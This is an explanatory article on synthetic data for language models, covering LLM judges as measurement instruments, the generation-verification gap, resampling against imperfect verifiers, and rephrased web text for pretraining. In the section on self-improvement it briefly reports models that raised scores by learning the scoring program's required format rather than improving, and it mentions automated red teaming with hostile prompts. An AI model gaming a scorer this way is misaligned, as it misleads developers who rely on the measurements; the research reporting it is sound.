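# Synthetic data for training and evaluating AI models: generating and judging

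## What counts as synthetic data, and how its uses divide

Synthetic data is material that a computer program produces in place of what people would otherwise have written, recorded or labeled. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a great deal of it. Developers use them to write training text and test questions for other models, and increasingly to grade the answers. Researchers disagree about whether a grade counts as data. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but generated conversations and generated grades also go wrong in different ways.

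### How developers build and test a language model

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To write sentences, the program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers don't set the weights by hand; a training procedure compares the model's predictions with examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

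The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned many facts and styles but only continues whatever text it receives.

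Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as customer questions paired with good replies, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score can come from people's preferences, from a mechanical check such as whether code runs, or from another model. A model that does the scoring is called a reward model, or a generative reward model if it writes its verdict as text.

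Evaluation measures a model's performance without changing its weights. The developer runs the model on a set of tasks, often a public benchmark, and compares its answers with the ground truth, the labels accepted as correct, usually because they came from human experts or a mechanical check. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Evaluation only works if the test questions stay out of the training text. If they leak in, a high score may reflect memorization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this contamination among the reasons why benchmark results are weak evidence of performance in real use.

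### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, synthetic data is a substitute for recorded material. The same report defines it as "artificially generated information that mimics real-world data" and credits it with making post-training less labor-intensive. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, MIT research scientist Kalyan Veeramachaneni similarly describes it as data that come from an algorithm rather than a real situation and are valuable because they statistically resemble real data. For language, that means sentences that look as though a person wrote them. By this standard, a model produces synthetic data when it writes ten thousand customer emails, but not when it sorts ten thousand real ones into complaints and compliments.

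The narrow sense is also the older one. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to simulations in the 1970s. For much of the past decade, synthetic data appealed as a way to protect privacy and balance datasets. Artificial records could replace sensitive ones, and artificial faces could fill out a photo collection that had too few people from some group. Making such data used to require special tools and knowledge of the field, but a language model can now produce it from a written request.

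Kapania and colleagues use the broad sense, which includes labels and scores. They do so because, when a model grades another model's answer (a practice called LLM-as-a-judge), the grade replaces one that a human rater would often have supplied. Usage varies elsewhere. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) counts generated labels as synthetic data but treats LLM judges as a separate application. A talk at PyCon Italia (2025), a conference for Python programmers, listed judging as a type of synthetic data, alongside rewriting and rationales. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, write mostly about generated text, tables and images, but their first example of data generation is a model that adds topic labels to existing datasets.

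The case against the broad sense is that a score is a measurement. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reports that Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan took this view in 2024, treating a language model's outputs as measurements of a quality that nobody can observe directly and holding them to the same standards as any other instrument's readings. A grade of four out of five for a particular answer can be wrong, whereas a generated complaint from an imaginary customer can be dull or implausible but has no correct version to compare it with. Someone who files grades under "data" may check whether there are enough of them and whether they are varied, but never whether they are right. Agreement between raters does not settle that question, since they can all agree on the wrong grade.

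I-have-a-reading arguments of this kind are correct about what a score is, but they leave out what people then do with it.

Model-generated scores and labels go into training sets and tables of results just as recorded data do, along with their errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains how these errors can bias an estimate. Write V for the true value, V̂ for the model's label and Δ = V̂ − V for the error. If a researcher uses the labels to estimate how V changes with some property W, a simple regression returns the true slope plus Cov(Δ, W)/Var(W). This extra term depends on how the error varies with W, not on the average error, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose a judge rates every answer from the new version of a chatbot 0.2 points too high and every answer from the old version 0.2 points too low. With equal numbers of answers from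 each, the average error is zero, but the new version's score relative to the old one is 0.4 points too high.

The damage can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues of research that relied on model-written labels. When they varied the model and the prompt, 31 percent of the hypotheses they tested led to incorrect conclusions, and a researcher acting in bad faith could have reversed 68 percent of the statistically significant effects by choosing the setup. Messing also had three judge models rate 141 responses from a demonstration set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. So a score partly reflects the model that produced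 it, much as a generated email does. That is a good reason to keep the broad sense of synthetic data, provided one still asks the measurement question of everything a judge produces.

### Two questions, four uses

A talk published by the AI Accelerator Institute in 2025 uses "synthetic data" in the broad sense, which includes judging, moderation and generative reward models, though the speaker concedes that others may define the term more narrowly. A table in the talk sorts all uses by whether the model generates material or judges it, and whether the result is used for training or evaluation. The talk offers practical advice to people who build AI products, and its argument for using synthetic data depends on the claim that checking is easier than producing. The two distinctions are useful whether or not that claim holds.

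A shop, for example, wants an assistant to answer refund requests. Its policy allows refunds on unopened goods within 30 days of purchase and on faulty goods within a year, but not on opened software. The shop has a few dozen real conversations on file, too few to train on, and one employee who knows the policy thoroughly.

It starts by asking a strong language model, the generator, to write five thousand practice dialogues in which an agent applies the policy correctly. Fine-tuning the assistant on these dialogues makes it a student model, which is a model that learns from material another model generated or selected. Fewer dialogues may be enough, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

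For testing, the shop uses a generator to simulate customers. One customer bought a kettle 31 days ago and insists that a clerk promised an exception. Another opened the software and says it is faulty. The generator can respond to whatever the assistant writes, so each test can run for ten turns and lead to situations that a fixed list of questions would not cover.

The employee has time to read perhaps fifty of the transcripts, so a judge model grades the rest. It receives the policy, the transcript and a rubric (a written list of criteria, such as "states the correct deadline") and returns a grade. The shop compares average grades to see whether this month's version is better than last month's.

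The same judge and rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several replies to one request, the judge scores each, and training makes replies like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Alternatively, the judge can remove poor practice dialogues before the assistant trains on them. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of filtering at a much larger scale, in which language models score documents for qualities such as educational value and smaller classifiers then imitate that scoring across huge collections of text.

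Suppose one of these models counts the 30 days from delivery, although the policy counts them from purchase. If the practice dialogues contain this mistake, the assistant learns to grant late refunds. If the generator also writes the expected outcome for each test customer, correct refusals are scored as failures. A judge with the same mistake makes the shop's evaluation report misleading, and using that judge for reward pushes the assistant toward the mistake. If all the models share it, the assistant grants late refunds and still passes every test.

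### The missing column

Once the assistant is open to the public, the shop adds one more model. It reads each customer's message and each draft reply, and blocks threats and replies that would reveal someone else's address. This is moderation. As in grading, the model reads a text, compares it with a written policy and returns a label. But here the label is used to decide whether a message goes through, within a second or so while a customer waits, rather than to train or measure the assistant. The talk includes moderation but lists only training and evaluation as uses, so the table needs a third column.

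| | Training | Evaluation | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generating** | Practice dialogues for fine-tuning | Test customers with difficult cases | The assistant's replies, which are the product itself |
| **Judging** | Scores that filter dialogues or serve as reward | Grades that compare versions | Moderation: pass or block each message |

The columns sort uses, and one piece of text can have several uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of automated red teaming, in which one model writes hostile prompts to find weaknesses in another before release. The developer can then fine-tune the second model on the prompts that exposed weaknesses, so test material becomes training material. The shop could do the same with its difficult customers, or with messages that the moderation model blocked. It would then need new test customers, because the old ones would no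 longer show how the assistant handles cases it wasn't trained on.

### What practitioners reported

Between May and August 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who were building generative AI and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organizations in the United States. The practitioners combined these uses, and described using models at nearly every stage of development. Some generated legal documents or medical records for training because privacy rules prevented access to real ones. Others simulated users, or had a model rate summaries from 1 to 7. Several did not at first consider such ratings synthetic data, or data of any kind, but on reflection called them "synthetic evaluation data."

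Cost explains much of the appeal. One participant compared automated red teaming with hiring security experts, who could spend 45 minutes on a single sample. Dozens of teams at another participant's organization ran evaluations every week, far more than human reviewers could score.

The generators were harder to steer than their users had hoped. One practitioner wanted simulated users with a range of cultural identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos." The prompt accidentally included one example that mentioned Mexican food, and it overrode the rest. The same person tried to use one safety-trained model to provoke another into stereotyping. When the second model refused, the first congratulated it, so the test produced nothing useful.

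Most participants checked their data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it. One team treated data as high quality if the generating model's own confidence was above 90 percent, and recognized that this was circular. Others knew their checks were weak and blamed deadlines.

The study's twenty-nine interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Nearly all the practitioners worked with text, and the models they named, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. The study does show that by mid-2024 developers were already using models to generate and to judge, in both training and evaluation. Some participants thought synthetic data was safe for training, which tolerates noise, but too risky for evaluation, and others thought the opposite. The refund example helps explain this disagreement. A few bad dialogues among five thousand probably do little harm, which favors the first group. But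 if the dialogues consistently get the deadline wrong, the assistant will learn the mistake, and only a test without the same mistake will catch it.

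## Is judging easier than generating?

The speaker who drew up the table of uses relied on the claim that checking is easier than producing. For example, checking a finished sudoku for repeated digits takes a minute or two, while solving one can take an hour. If checking is also easier for language models, a developer can have a model write many answers, have the same model pick out the good ones, and train it on those. The model would then improve without help from people or a stronger model. This works for some tasks, but on others models are no better at checking than at answering.

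### Three conditions for self-improvement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split the procedure into generating, verifying and updating, and identified a condition for each step.

The model has to generate answers that vary in quality. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the judge has no better one to choose. Developers get variety by sampling, which draws each next word at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so it gives no variety.

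A judge's scores can be too generous or too harsh overall and still work for verification, as long as better answers to a question tend to get higher scores. Giving the higher-scoring answers more weight then raises the average quality.

When updating, training has to preserve the gain, so that the new model answers about as well as the filtered answers it learned from.

The generation-verification gap measures the verifying step on its own. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers from a generator f, and J(f[g]) for the average after a judge g has filtered or reweighted them. Then

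gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

The name is slightly misleading, because the formula doesn't compare a judge's accuracy with a generator's. If a generator is right 90 percent of the time and the judge approves everything, the judge is also right 90 percent of the time, but the gap is zero. When f and g are the same model and the gap is positive, the model can improve on its own output. If training loses at most ε of the filtered quality, the new model is better than the old one by at least the gap minus ε.

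The relative gap accounts for how much room there was to improve. For each question, it divides the gain from filtering by the difference between the original average and a perfect score, then averages the results across questions. A generator that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain only one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

### What a filter does to good and bad generators

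A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The table shows this judge's results on 1,000 answers from a generator that is right 40 percent of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 5 percent of the time, assuming that all questions are equally hard.

| | 40% correct at the start | 5% correct at the start |
|---|---|---|
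| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 360 of 400 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 180 of 600 | 285 of 950 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 67% | 14% |
| Gap | 27 points | 9 points |
| Relative gap | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The judge is equally good in both columns. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 only become 3 to 19. For 67 percent of the weaker generator's approved answers to be correct, the judge would have to multiply the odds by 38, which requires a specificity of almost 0.98. Perfect sensitivity would only raise the share from 14 to 15 percent. On hard tasks, the accuracy of the approved answers depends almost entirely on how rarely the judge approves a wrong one.

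Real judges' rates also vary. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems with known solutions. Sensitivity rose as the problems got easier. Specificity fell as the generator got stronger, because strong models make more convincing mistakes. A sensitivity of 0.9 is therefore optimistic for the 5 percent column, where the problems are hard. With a sensitivity of 0.6, fewer than 10 percent of the accepted answers would be correct.

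Weak generators benefit from this pattern. Using GPT-4o as the judge closed about three quarters of the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B. But Zhou and colleagues also found cases where GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. These cases involved strong generators, or problems that were very easy or very hard.

### Early measurements of the gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi base models that are now well out of date. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of math problems and checked each answer once.

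Although the smallest models, with half a billion weights, solved some of the problems, they mostly showed no gap or a negative one. Llama-2 7B, which has seven billion weights, did too. One exception was the smallest Qwen-2 model, which gained 3.4 points with one method of checking.

The judging method mattered for larger models too. A verdict can come from the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct", or from having the model reason in writing and then give a score. Medium-sized models sometimes showed no gap with the first method but always showed one with the second. Combining methods helped further. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three filters used separately gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points each, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7.

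When the researchers paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator. This favors having a strong model check a weaker one's work. A developer with a leading model has no stronger judge, so it has the greatest need for self-improvement but a less favorable pairing. However, when models reasoned before scoring their own outputs, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute.

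A task can be easy to check in principle, as sudoku is, and still be hard for a particular model to check. On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering substantially helped only the largest models. It raised the share that Qwen-2 72B solved from 9 to 26 percent, but the 7B version solved 2 percent and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had read plenty of checked math during pretraining but very little checked sudoku.

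Improvement after training can also be deceptive. Two of the models improved by more than their gap allowed, which looked like a bonus until the researchers found that they had simply learned to put answers in the format that the scoring program required. (Over repeated rounds, the real gains faded quickly.)

Later research hasn't settled how large a model must be to benefit from its own feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with one billion weights often turned correct solutions into wrong ones while revising them, and that models with 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback. It also cites other work in which models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did improve. Whether a model benefits probably depends on the task and the model family as much as on size.

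### Facts, computation and taste

Some questions, such as trivia, have no solution to check step by step. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and found gaps of less than one point, even for a model that answered 41 percent correctly. Their explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and needs it equally for answering and for checking.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue that researchers have used one name for three different gaps. The computational gap concerns problems like sudoku, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it. The aesthetic gap is between recognizing a great poem and writing one, and nobody can measure it objectively. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it on a list.

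To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them throughout training. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a while, some were well above chance at judging whether Hoibalbali was the cure, but almost never named it when asked for one. The ability to verify also lasted longer. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon stopped producing the invented ones but could still verify many of them.

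The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models now produced the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and new ones. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answers were now wrong. If the shop with the refund assistant cuts its deadline from 30 days to 14 and trains its judge on the new policy, the judge could easily approve replies that give either deadline. Putting the current policy in the judge's prompt is a sensible precaution.

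Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. If two fans disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept the right score and reject the wrong one about 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88). More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how well it recalled or judged scores.

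This seems to contradict the trivia result. The difference may be partly because the models are newer, but the basketball test also used altered versions of the true scores as wrong answers, whereas the trivia test used the models' own mistakes. A model that incorrectly recalls a score as 98–91 will probably also accept 98–91 when asked to check it. So a model can be good at judging answers from other sources and still be bad at catching its own errors, which self-improvement requires.

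### Choosing the best answer and approving a single one

Judging tasks vary considerably in difficulty. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that, on two popular benchmarks, models were far better at picking the correct answer from a list than at producing it themselves. But when they had to decide whether a single answer was correct, with nothing to compare it with, they did only about as well as at producing one, and the smaller models did worse. A model can eliminate options when it has a list, but it often has to solve the problem to check a single answer.

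Even picking from a list can be hard if the wrong options are plausible enough. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. If a person and a model generate equally well, then, the person should understand the material noticeably better. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing responses but lost to them at choosing the right response from a set. In one summarization task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 also misread its own work. It wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

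These results are weaker evidence against the claim than they appear, because a model can judge worse than people do and still judge better than it generates, as the image models in the same study did. The summarization result does show that a judge's accuracy on obvious mistakes does not predict its accuracy on subtle ones.

Models may also have become better at judging relative to generating since 2023. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write like, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s. They then gave each model its own low-scoring answers as wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could usually recognize that their own answers were weak. But they were choosing from a list, which is the easier kind of judging.

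A model that gets better at generating doesn't necessarily get better at judging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its own solutions. Training it to check its solutions did make it better at solving problems, on several benchmarks by as much as ordinary training. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an "illusory" generation-verification gap among the reasons self-correction fails, citing doubts that models are reliably better at telling their good answers from their bad ones than at generating a good one. A developer who wants a good judge should measure how well the model judges directly and, if necessary, train it to judge.

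### What a model can learn from its own output

A model that teaches itself seems to have nothing to learn, because its answers contain no new information about the world. The data-processing inequality, from information theory, makes this worry precise. If everything a model knows about the world came from its training data, processing its output cannot yield more information about the world than the model already contains.

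Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but reply that the model contains knowledge that is hard to extract. Suppose the first word of an answer is A with probability 60 percent and B with probability 40 percent. After A, there are five equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 12 percent. After B, one ending has a probability of 90 percent, so that complete answer has a probability of 36 percent. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at each step, starts with A and produces a 12 percent answer. It misses the B answer, even though the model assigns that answer three times the probability and would rate it higher if given both to compare.

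The researchers use "sharpening" to mean training that moves a model toward the answers it already rates highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer. They drew 50 answers per question, kept the most probable one, and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved by 19 percent over greedy decoding on math problems and by 12 percent on logic puzzles, but by less than 2 percent on grade-school arithmetic. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version saved during training.

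Before fine-tuning, choosing the most probable of several answers beat plain sampling for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, and sometimes drawing more answers made the results worse. One cause was that weak models' ratings had little relation to correctness. Another was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so the procedure could favor answers that skipped the reasoning. Huang and colleagues did not test written verdicts from a model judge, although their theory allows for them.

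The theory also implies that filtering can only find an answer that the model sometimes gives. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 20, it takes about 20 draws on average to see it once. If the probability is 1 in a billion, it takes about a billion draws, which is impractical. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples has to grow with the average of one over this probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can get around the limit in theory, under additional assumptions.

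Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, question whether the inequality is the right tool. It describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who can already derive every consequence of a rule. Real learners have limited computing power, so they can learn something new when those consequences are worked out. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games given only the rules and no human games. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it.

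AlphaZero had an advantage that most language models lack, since the rules of a game determine exactly who won. But the general point holds, and it helps to explain why self-improvement works better for math than for trivia. Thinking longer can help a model find a proof, but not a fact it hasn't seen and can't deduce. If the judge runs the generated code or looks something up, it brings in outside information, and the objection no longer applies.

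### Sampling until something passes

With an imperfect judge, it is tempting to make up for its mistakes by generating more answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what this achieves. Let a be the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that the judge accepts an answer at all. If a system draws N answers and submits a random one of those accepted, it succeeds with probability

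(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For the generator that is right 40 percent of the time, a is 0.36 and s is 0.54. With one try, the system succeeds 36 percent of the time, worse than with no judge, because the judge sometimes rejects the only answer available. With four tries, it succeeds 64 percent of the time. More tries can only bring the success rate closer to a/s, the same 67 percent as in the table. Ten tries will include a correct answer more than 99 percent of the time, but the judge can't reliably identify it.

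Iyengar found both effects in real data. When a programming agent had only one try at each task, filtering its work through a judge lowered its success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. Given enough tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 98 percent of the problems in one math set, but choosing its most common answer got only about 43 percent right. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In another math set, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference. On difficult science questions, the same change improved results by as much as 4.8 points.

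*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines the ceiling in programming, where the judge is a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. A solution was counted as correct only if it also passed a much more thorough set of tests. Among solutions that passed the unit tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, these solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of tries would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

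This is compatible with another of Iyengar's results, that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass: 31 percent for GPT-4o, against 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Those percentages are shares of all wrong programs, while the other study measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and 5 percent of its 900 wrong ones pass. Then 45 of its 145 passing programs are wrong, or 31 percent. If a strong model gets 900 right and 30 percent of its 100 wrong ones pass, only 30 of its 930 passing programs are wrong, or 3 percent, because it makes far fewer mistakes.

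More tries can even make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, took away points for a wrong one that passed, and gave zero if nothing passed. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computation. Easy tasks get solved in the first few tries, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With that penalty, a system needs more than 80 percent of its accepted answers to be correct to gain points on average, so the judge in the table, at 67 percent, would lose points.

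Developers use the same procedure to build training sets, keeping the outputs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that a weak generator and an imperfect judge can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, though they didn't test this. One program they examined was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed and would have entered a training set as a correct example.

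## Generated text for pretraining

Most pretraining text can't be checked with tests, as a program can, and there is far too much of it for people to read. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). There is less good web text than that. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering removed about 90 percent of the data from two popular collections of web pages, leaving at most a trillion unique tokens in each. A developer can train on the same pages several times, but the benefit fades after about four passes. Developers can use generated text to get more out of the pages or to replace them.

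### Rewriting a document or writing a new one

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document in a specified format, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Textbook generation starts with only a topic or a few keywords, and the model writes a chapter using information learned in training.

A model that rephrases existing text takes its facts from that text, so a small, cheap model may be good enough. A model that generates a textbook can draw only on what it learned in training, including any mistakes. Cosmopedia, a public collection of more than 39 million generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, needed a fairly large model, Mixtral.

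Generated textbooks may help mainly because they are dense. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) compared Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages, written by a smaller model from a one-line prompt. When each was mixed half and half with web text, their average benchmark scores were within half a point of each other. Both scored one to two points higher than training on the web pages twice.

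### From web page to training text

Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, illustrates each step of a rephrasing pipeline. To build it, Su and colleagues started with 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They extracted the text, kept the English pages and removed duplicates, which left 4.4 trillion tokens.

Next, developers had to judge which pages were good, and some used small classifiers that imitate a large model's scores. The best known, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, was trained on about 460,000 web pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A quirk in the large model's ratings can therefore determine whether billions of pages it never rated are kept.

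Su and colleagues compared this classifier with one from the DCLM dataset that had learned to recognize instructions and popular explanations from an internet forum. In one snapshot, 11.4 million pages got a high-quality rating from at least one of the two classifiers, but only 10 percent of those got it from both. So the team combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores. The combination labeled 25 percent of the text as high quality, compared with 9 to 14 percent for each classifier alone, and benchmark results did not get worse.

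The team also checked whether the scores predicted anything useful. They sorted the pages into 20 groups by score, continued training a partly trained model on each group, and relabeled the groups according to the model's benchmark results. This tests the judge against what the developer wants, at least on average.

The prompts depended on the quality of each page. The generator, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrote the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia to clean them up. For the best pages, it also wrote condensed passages, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs. A page on dental care, for instance, led to a multiple-choice question about what flossing prevents. The generator worked on short pieces of each page because it oversimplified longer ones.

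A filter then deleted unfinished outputs and most outputs under 50 tokens, and stripped stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version." The filter did not compare the rewrites with their sources, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they never verified the facts. They then mixed the 1.9 trillion generated tokens with the 4.4 trillion original ones, placing question-and-answer pairs directly after their source passages.

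Rewriting the low-quality pages raised a model's average benchmark score from 52.5 to 54.0. But its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and the team suspects that the rewrites introduced some misinformation. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the high-quality pages with rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

### How much to mix in

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out when generated text helps. The models had up to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A separate model with 7 billion weights rewrote Common Crawl pages in clear, encyclopedic English or as questions and answers, and also wrote textbook chapters. The researchers measured the trained models' loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better.

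Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets.

A speed-up that large can come from a modest improvement in the model. Kang and colleagues describe the loss L after D tokens with the formula

L = E + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. Suppose β is 0.3. A mixture that removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to E is then worth 0.6^(−1/0.3), or about 5.5 times as much data, because ordinary training makes such slow progress by that stage. The comparison also used unfiltered web pages, which left a lot for rewriting to clean up.

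In a finer search, about 30 percent was the best share for encyclopedic rewrites at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 percent toward 30 percent as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, got their best results with 60 to 80 percent rephrased text. The conflict probably comes from the choice of test. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted curves for several kinds of test and found that the best share levels off at 32 percent for predicting general web text and at 77 percent for answering questions. For math and code it rises to 100 percent. Kang and colleagues measured the prediction of general text, while Niklaus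 and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions. (The figure for math and code says as much about the rewriter, which had trained on better math and code than the web pages contained.)

The best share also depends on the computing budget, since rewriting costs something too. For a model with N weights, D training tokens and a share R of rewrites from a generator with M weights, Roberts and colleagues put the number of calculations at about

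6ND + 4MRD.

The first term is for training and the second for rewriting. When rewritten text makes up 32 percent of the training data, a generator with 1.7 billion weights adds 21 percent to the compute needed to train a model its own size, but less than 2 percent for a model with 22 billion weights. On general web text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at the smallest compute budget to 32 percent at a budget about 3,000 times larger. Earlier estimates, including the 30 percent from Kang and colleagues, did not count the compute used for rewriting.

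### Which format, and which generator

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens to compare prompts, generators and sources. In the main comparison of prompts, a generator with 1 billion weights rewrote high-quality FineWeb pages. They mixed the rewrites equally with original pages of the same quality, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens of the mixture, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

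| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best web dataset tested | 13.77 |
| **Original pages plus rewrites as:** | |
| Math word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
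| Guided rewrites, with planning first | 13.72 |
| Condensed passages | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style articles | 13.14 |
| Lists of key facts | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Extracted knowledge in textbook style | 11.81 |

Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM as their baseline, and only five formats beat it, though all but one improved on the original pages. Repeating a run with different random starting points changed scores by up to about half a point, so the order of neighboring rows means little, but the gap between math problems and summaries is too large to be noise.

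Some of the gain comes from the generated text resembling the tests. With a different generator, the table format scored almost 19 points above DCLM on a reading-comprehension benchmark. It did worse on HellaSwag, where the task is to predict how an everyday scene continues. Including the original pages helps make up for this weakness. Leaving them out lowered the average for tutorials from 14.30 to 12.32 but made almost no difference for math problems.

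Larger generators did not reliably help. With the math prompt, increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion weights raised the score from 13.80 to 15.31, but a generator with 27 billion weights scored 14.76. When the model being trained had 6.2 billion weights, the score was 0.21 points higher with a 12-billion generator than with the 1-billion one, a difference well within the noise. The guided rewrite was an exception. Its score rose to 14.58 with a 4-billion generator, perhaps because its instructions are harder to follow.

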